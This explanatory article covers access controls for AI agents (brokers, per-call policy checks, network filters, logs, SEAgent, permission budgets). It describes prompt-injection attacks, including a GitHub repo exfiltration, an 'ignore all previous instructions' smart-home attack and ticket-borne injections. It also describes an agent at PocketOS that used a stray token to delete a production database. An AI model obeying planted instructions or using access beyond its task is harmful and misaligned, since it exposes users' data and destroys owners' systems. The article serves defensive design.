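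Limiting what a token can do is harder than limiting how long it lasts. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (project folder) that the user can access. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. In a reported attack, someone planted an instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code.

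An agent can also do harm before its access expires, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Expiry doesn't necessarily cancel work that has already started, either. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a message can stay queued after the approval for it has ended, and that an agent may repeat an operation because it never received confirmation that the first attempt worked.

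### A broker that holds the secret

If the agent holds the database password, a planted instruction can get the agent to reveal it. A credential broker prevents this by holding the password in a program separate from the agent. The agent sends the broker a description of the change it wants, and the broker checks whether the agent's permissions allow it. If they do, the broker uses the password to make the change and returns only the result.

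In SUDP, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, a user approves a standard description of an operation. A custodian program that holds the credentials then carries out that operation, so the agent can't use the approval for something else.

A broker protects the password much better than it protects the data. If the order agent requests a harmful change that its permissions allow, the broker will make it. The broker may also hold a powerful credential, so a flaw in its checks could let an agent use the broker to make changes the agent isn't permitted to make, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

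### A policy check on each tool call

A policy check examines a single tool call just before it runs. It uses the agent's identity, the tool's name and the arguments, which are the values the agent has filled in, such as an order number and a new postcode. The check can allow the call, refuse it or send it to a person. It can therefore stop an agent from using a legitimate tool on the wrong record, which a broad token would allow. In Progent, a research system from 2025, the check applies written conditions to each call, and the agent needs approval before its policy can expand.

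*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that subtracts the permissions an agent has from those a call needs, and allows the call only if nothing is left. Each permission combines an action with a set of resources, such as writing to a calendar on 15 October. If an agent with only that permission tries to move a meeting from 15 to 16 October, the system refuses the call because the move also requires permission to write to 16 October.

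AC4A depends on the calendar's developers to specify correctly which permissions each call needs and to write the subtraction function. If that function leaves too much over, AC4A will block some legitimate calls, but it won't grant access the user never gave.

The check also has to operate at a level where the effect of an action is visible. A browser agent acts by clicking and typing, and a rule about clicks can't easily distinguish saving an address from deleting an order. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss ceLLMate, which instead checks the web requests that those clicks produce. Similarly, an agent with a command line can write a script that contacts the database directly. A check that examines only calls to the official order tool would miss the script's requests.

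### Network limits

A network filter can block that script. It allows or blocks each of the agent's connections based on the destination. The shop could let the order agent reach only the broker, which would stop it from connecting directly to the database or sending customer data to an unknown website. On an employee's laptop, a company can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and connections it can use.

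A filter that checks only addresses can't distinguish a read from a deletion sent to the same address. In the GitHub attack, the agent read the private code from GitHub and published it there too. A company that allowed connections to GitHub, as most software teams must, would have allowed both steps.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

The log records each call but doesn't allow or block it. Each entry should include the agent's identity, the person it was working for, the arguments, the decision to allow or block the call, and the values before and after. The broker or the policy check should write these entries to a separate account where the agent has no permission to change them, so that an agent that deletes data can't also delete the evidence. The old values help staff restore the data.

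Booth and colleagues ask how companies can make agents log both their actions and their intent in a way that others can verify. Verifying actions is mostly an engineering problem. Intent is harder to verify because the only direct record of it is the model's own explanation, which may be wrong even if the log is tamper-proof.

### A policy for correcting orders

The shop might write this policy for its agent:

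| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Who may call | The order-correction agent, on behalf of a named support employee |
| Tools | Read a customer's profile, read an order, update an order |
| Size of each change | One field of one order |
| Fields it may change | Delivery name, street, town and postcode |
| Orders it may change | Those with an open correction ticket that have not yet shipped |
| Daily limit | 200 orders |
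| Anything else | Refuse |

A customer reports that the last letter is missing from the postcode on order 48213, and the support desk opens ticket 9071. The agent calls the update tool with the order number, the ticket number, the field "postcode" and the value "BS1 4DJ". The policy check allows the call because the ticket is open and belongs to that order, the parcel hasn't shipped, and the agent has changed only 36 orders so far that day.

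Later, the agent notices 60 orders that look like duplicates and tries to delete them. The policy has no rule that allows deletion, so the policy check blocks the request, and would do so even if all 60 were duplicates. The shop should also deny the broker's database account permission to delete orders, so that the database would reject the request if a bug in the policy check let it through.

The following week, a faulty import removes the flat numbers from 180 orders, and the support desk opens a ticket for each. The agent finds a complete address in each customer's profile and copies it to the order. But 70 of these customers had entered a new address when they ordered and never updated their profiles. On their orders, the agent has replaced an address that was missing only the flat number with an old one.

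Every call in this batch follows the policy. The tickets are open, the parcels are still in the warehouse, the fields are on the list and the agent stays below its daily limit. If nobody notices before the parcels leave, 70 of them will go to the wrong address. The shop can restore the records from the previous values in the log, but recalling the parcels would be harder.

### The gap between permission and intention

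The shop wants each parcel to go where the customer wants it. Its policy check can only test what the shop's systems record, such as the status of a ticket. The check can't determine where the customer wants the parcel, so the shop can't write that goal into its policy as a rule.

Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that AC4A can check whether the user has permitted an action, but not whether it is the right one. In their example, a user asks an agent to find room in a calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting other events. AC4A would prevent this if the agent could only read the calendar. But if the user had let the agent change events that day, because it might need to move one, AC4A would also allow the deletions, unless the calendar treated deletion as a separate action.

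*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation more formally. For any request, T is the smallest set of actions, including their arguments, needed to fulfil it. An agent escalates its privileges when it takes an action outside T, even if its credential allows that action.

The researchers call T "oracle-defined", meaning that someone would need perfect knowledge to list it, and say that it often isn't known in advance. There may also be more than one way to do a job, so T may not be unique. A company has to write a policy that allows some other set of actions, P, and hope that it is close to T. Two kinds of error follow:

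- An action in P but outside T is permitted but unnecessary, and it may be harmful. Copying an old address onto an order is one.
- An action in T but outside P is necessary but forbidden. If an employee asks the agent to remove real duplicates, the deletion is one.

The shop could narrow the gap by requiring that a new street address contain all of the old one. The agent could then add a flat number but not replace the street. This rule would have saved most of the 70 orders, but it would also block corrections for customers who got the street wrong, which is the kind of mistake the shop bought the agent to fix. The shop would also have had to think of the rule before the faulty import.

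### PocketOS against each control

The agent at PocketOS was working in staging when it found Jer Crane's token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production volume. The table covers each control separately, as if it were the only one the company had.

| Control | Would it have stopped the deletion alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for the agent | No | Railway would still have accepted Crane's token from whoever sent it |
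| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Yes, if they had replaced Crane's token | An expired token, or one that could only change web addresses, would have failed |
| Credential broker | Yes, if it had held every token | The agent would have found no token in the file |
| Policy check on each tool call | Only if it had examined the agent's web requests | A check limited to the agent's official tools might not have covered a request sent straight to Railway |
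| Network limits | Yes, if the agent's task didn't need Railway's API | The agent could not have sent the request |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | No | They would only have helped explain the deletion afterwards |

Four of the six controls could each have prevented the deletion on its own, but only under certain conditions. Short-lived credentials and the broker would have worked only if they had covered a token that Crane had made for a different purpose. If PocketOS had given the agent a perfect credential of its own but left Crane's token in the file, the agent could still have used that token to delete the database.

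A separate identity might have helped indirectly. If the agent had run under its own account on the computer, file permissions could have kept it from opening Crane's files, and it might never have found the token.

Crane may not have been able to create a narrow enough token, because Railway's narrower tokens apparently limited where the holder could act but not what it could do there. Crane would have had more control over a broker or a network filter. However, the agent was repairing a credential in a staging environment hosted at Railway, so it may have had a legitimate reason to contact Railway's API. In that case, a network filter that only checked addresses would have let the deletion through.

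### A tested system: SEAgent

SEAgent, built by Ji and colleagues, uses mandatory access control, in which administrators set rules that neither users nor programs can waive. An administrator labels each agent, tool and document store with security attributes. While the agents work, SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved among them. Before each step, it checks the path so far against its policies and either allows the step, blocks it or asks the user.

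One of the SEAgent researchers' demonstrations shows why they prefer fixed rules to training. In a simulated smart home, a guest may leave messages but only the owner may open the front door. The researchers attacked a model that others had trained to resist planted instructions. They combined the owner's request to read the guests' messages with an order to ignore all previous instructions and open the door. The attack still had a high chance of working. With SEAgent, an administrator could forbid any path from a guest's message to the tool that opens the door.

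Ji and colleagues evaluated SEAgent on four benchmarks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo tested whether it stopped attacks, while API-Bank and a set of tasks from AWS tested whether agents could still do useful work. They report these results:

| Measure | SEAgent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0% | |
| Tasks completed, single agent | About the same as with no protection | IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, completed up to 34% fewer |
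| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Very few in most scenarios | Up to 20% for IsolateGPT on tasks with several tools |
| Goals reached, several agents | Up to 10.7% more than without SEAgent | |
| Delay, several agents | About the same as without SEAgent | |

The improvement with several agents is surprising, since security systems normally hinder agents' work. SEAgent also selects which parts of earlier conversations to pass on, and the agents processed over 38% less text, so irrelevant material may have distracted them less.

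The 0% is impressive, but it covers only the attacks in the benchmarks. An administrator who mislabels a tool could leave open a path that the tests didn't cover. The researchers also assume that an agent exceeds its task only when an attacker tricks it, so their tests don't measure how SEAgent would handle an agent that looks for another token after an ordinary error, as happened at PocketOS. An administrator might be able to write a policy against that, but nobody has measured whether it would work.

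### Two designs with less evidence

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with two case studies. One is a game of noughts and crosses that shows how the system's parts work together. In the other, an agent books a flight using Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With AC4A, a user can let an agent see only the last five transactions on a credit card. Case studies like these can show that a permission system works with real websites, but not how many attacks it would stop or how often it would interfere with legitimate tasks.

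Parkinson and colleagues have only a short simulation of their permission budget, part of a design they call elastic least privilege. The budget slowly refills, and the agent can see what each extra permission would cost. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is:

cost per minute = s × (total weight of the extra permissions held)

Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The multiplier s is 1 / (1 − p), where p is the fraction of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two that the session has already had, so one property gives 1.5 and two give 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third.

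In the simulation, the agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 a minute. It has already read public issues, which count as untrusted input, when its user asks it to fix a failing build. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together would use 12, because the ability to write to a public repository adds a second property and raises s to 3. An agent that tries to save units first requests only read access, for six minutes, which uses 9 units. It then adds write access, which brings the rate to 14 units a minute with the surcharge, and gives up both permissions six minutes later. It uses 93 units in total, compared with 240 if it had requested both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

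The simulation then repeats the GitHub attack. The agent follows a planted instruction to collect private code and requests one more private repository every minute. It goes from using 3.5 units a minute to 49.3, and it doesn't have enough for a ninth repository. By then it has been able to read eight of them for several minutes, long enough to copy their contents. When it tries to publish the code, the system blocks it because publishing would add the third property.

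In the paper's simulation, the ban on combining all three properties prevented the theft, and the budget only limited how much the agent could read. The numbers were chosen to illustrate the idea, and the paper says the simulation isn't an experimental result. Nobody yet knows whether agents would respond to the prices. An agent might ignore them, or save its budget by leaving the job unfinished.

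### Writing the policy before the task

It is easy to write a policy for the order agent because it does one job. But companies also want agents that can repair an outage or work through a list of unrelated requests. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They don't answer the question because their paper was meant to collect answers from others.

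A model can write a policy for each task. Conseca, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, does this using information that the company has marked as trusted. But people describe tasks vaguely, and the details needed to fill in the policy are often in material that an attacker could have written, such as the shop's tickets, which contain customers' own words. If a customer writes in a ticket that the manager has approved changing another order too, the agent can check that claim, but it can't count as an approval under the policy.

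Access controls are also harder to apply when an employee gives the agent a new task halfway through a conversation. The safest course is to clear the agent's context and write a new policy. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, this is secure but makes the agent less useful, because it loses what it has learned. If the agent keeps its context, untrusted text from the old task may influence the new policy.

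### Harmless permissions that combine into harm

Permissions that are each reasonable can be unsafe in combination. The order agent can read customer profiles and edit the address fields on orders. Suppose a customer submits a ticket with an instruction to copy another customer's phone number into the street line of the sender's own order. If the agent obeys, the sender can open the order page and read the number. The policy allows the edit because the ticket is open, the order hasn't shipped and the street line is a field the agent may edit.

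The agent reads text from strangers, sees private data and writes where outsiders can look, and Meta warns against combining all three. The shop could protect its other customers by letting the agent read only the profile of the customer named on the ticket. But the shop would first have to notice the combination, which isn't obvious from a list of individual permissions.

Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorising agents. The two main gaps they identify in existing systems are enforcement while the agent is running and "aggregation bounds", or limits on what an agent can do with its permissions combined.

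A single permission can reveal more than anyone intended. Sharma and Grossman give the example of an agent that is allowed to read this week's calendar but not next week's. If an event is marked "weekly", the agent can work out part of next week's schedule.

Elastic least privilege limits which capabilities an agent can combine, but it also blocks some legitimate work. For example, a developer may want an agent to move private code into a public repository, which requires reading private data and writing in public. If the agent has also read untrusted text, the system blocks the move. A new session doesn't help if it has to read the same material. The developer needs an exception from the owner, or a trusted process that cleans the data and passes it to a separate session.

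### Credentials outside the broker

The guarantees that Parkinson and colleagues offer hold only if every action an agent can take goes through the program that issues its credentials. They call this the most demanding of their four assumptions. If a tool has stored its own token, or a developer has left one in a file, the agent may have access that the program did not grant and has no record of.

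NIST expects agents to find such gaps, so it tells companies to manage tokens properly across the whole organisation, not just for their agents. This is much more work than setting up one broker, and a company can never be quite sure it has finished.

An agent may also get a credential by asking for it. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation, which can be used to ask the user for more information during a task. Using it for sensitive information goes against the protocol's guidance, but an employee who wants the job done might still paste in a password. The agent could then act as that employee, and the log would attribute its actions to the employee.

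### Rules too tight to work with

A company can reduce most of these risks by tightening its policy, but a policy that is too tight stops the agent from doing its job. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents completed up to a third fewer tasks with IsolateGPT. Parkinson and colleagues note that a budget can be too small for the agent to be useful, or too large to provide the resistance it was meant to.

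People usually respond to tight rules by loosening them, and they rarely tighten them again. They complain when a missing permission stops their work, but nobody notices an extra one. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privileges than they needed, and a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. The vendor may have had a product to sell, and unused permissions do no harm until someone misuses them. But these figures describe conventional programs and accounts, whose needs are easier to predict than an agent's.

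Regular reviews of an agent's permissions could help. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the system should propose making a permission permanent if the agent keeps requesting it, and removing permissions the agent doesn't use, with the owner deciding each time. They warn that additions that each look reasonable can together give the agent too much access.

At the shop, the agent's attempt to delete 60 duplicate orders might be the start of this. If the import produces duplicates every week, staff will get tired of removing them by hand, and someone will add a rule that lets the agent delete orders marked as duplicates. The policy check can confirm that an order is marked, but if the agent also does the marking, it can delete any order it mistakes for a duplicate.
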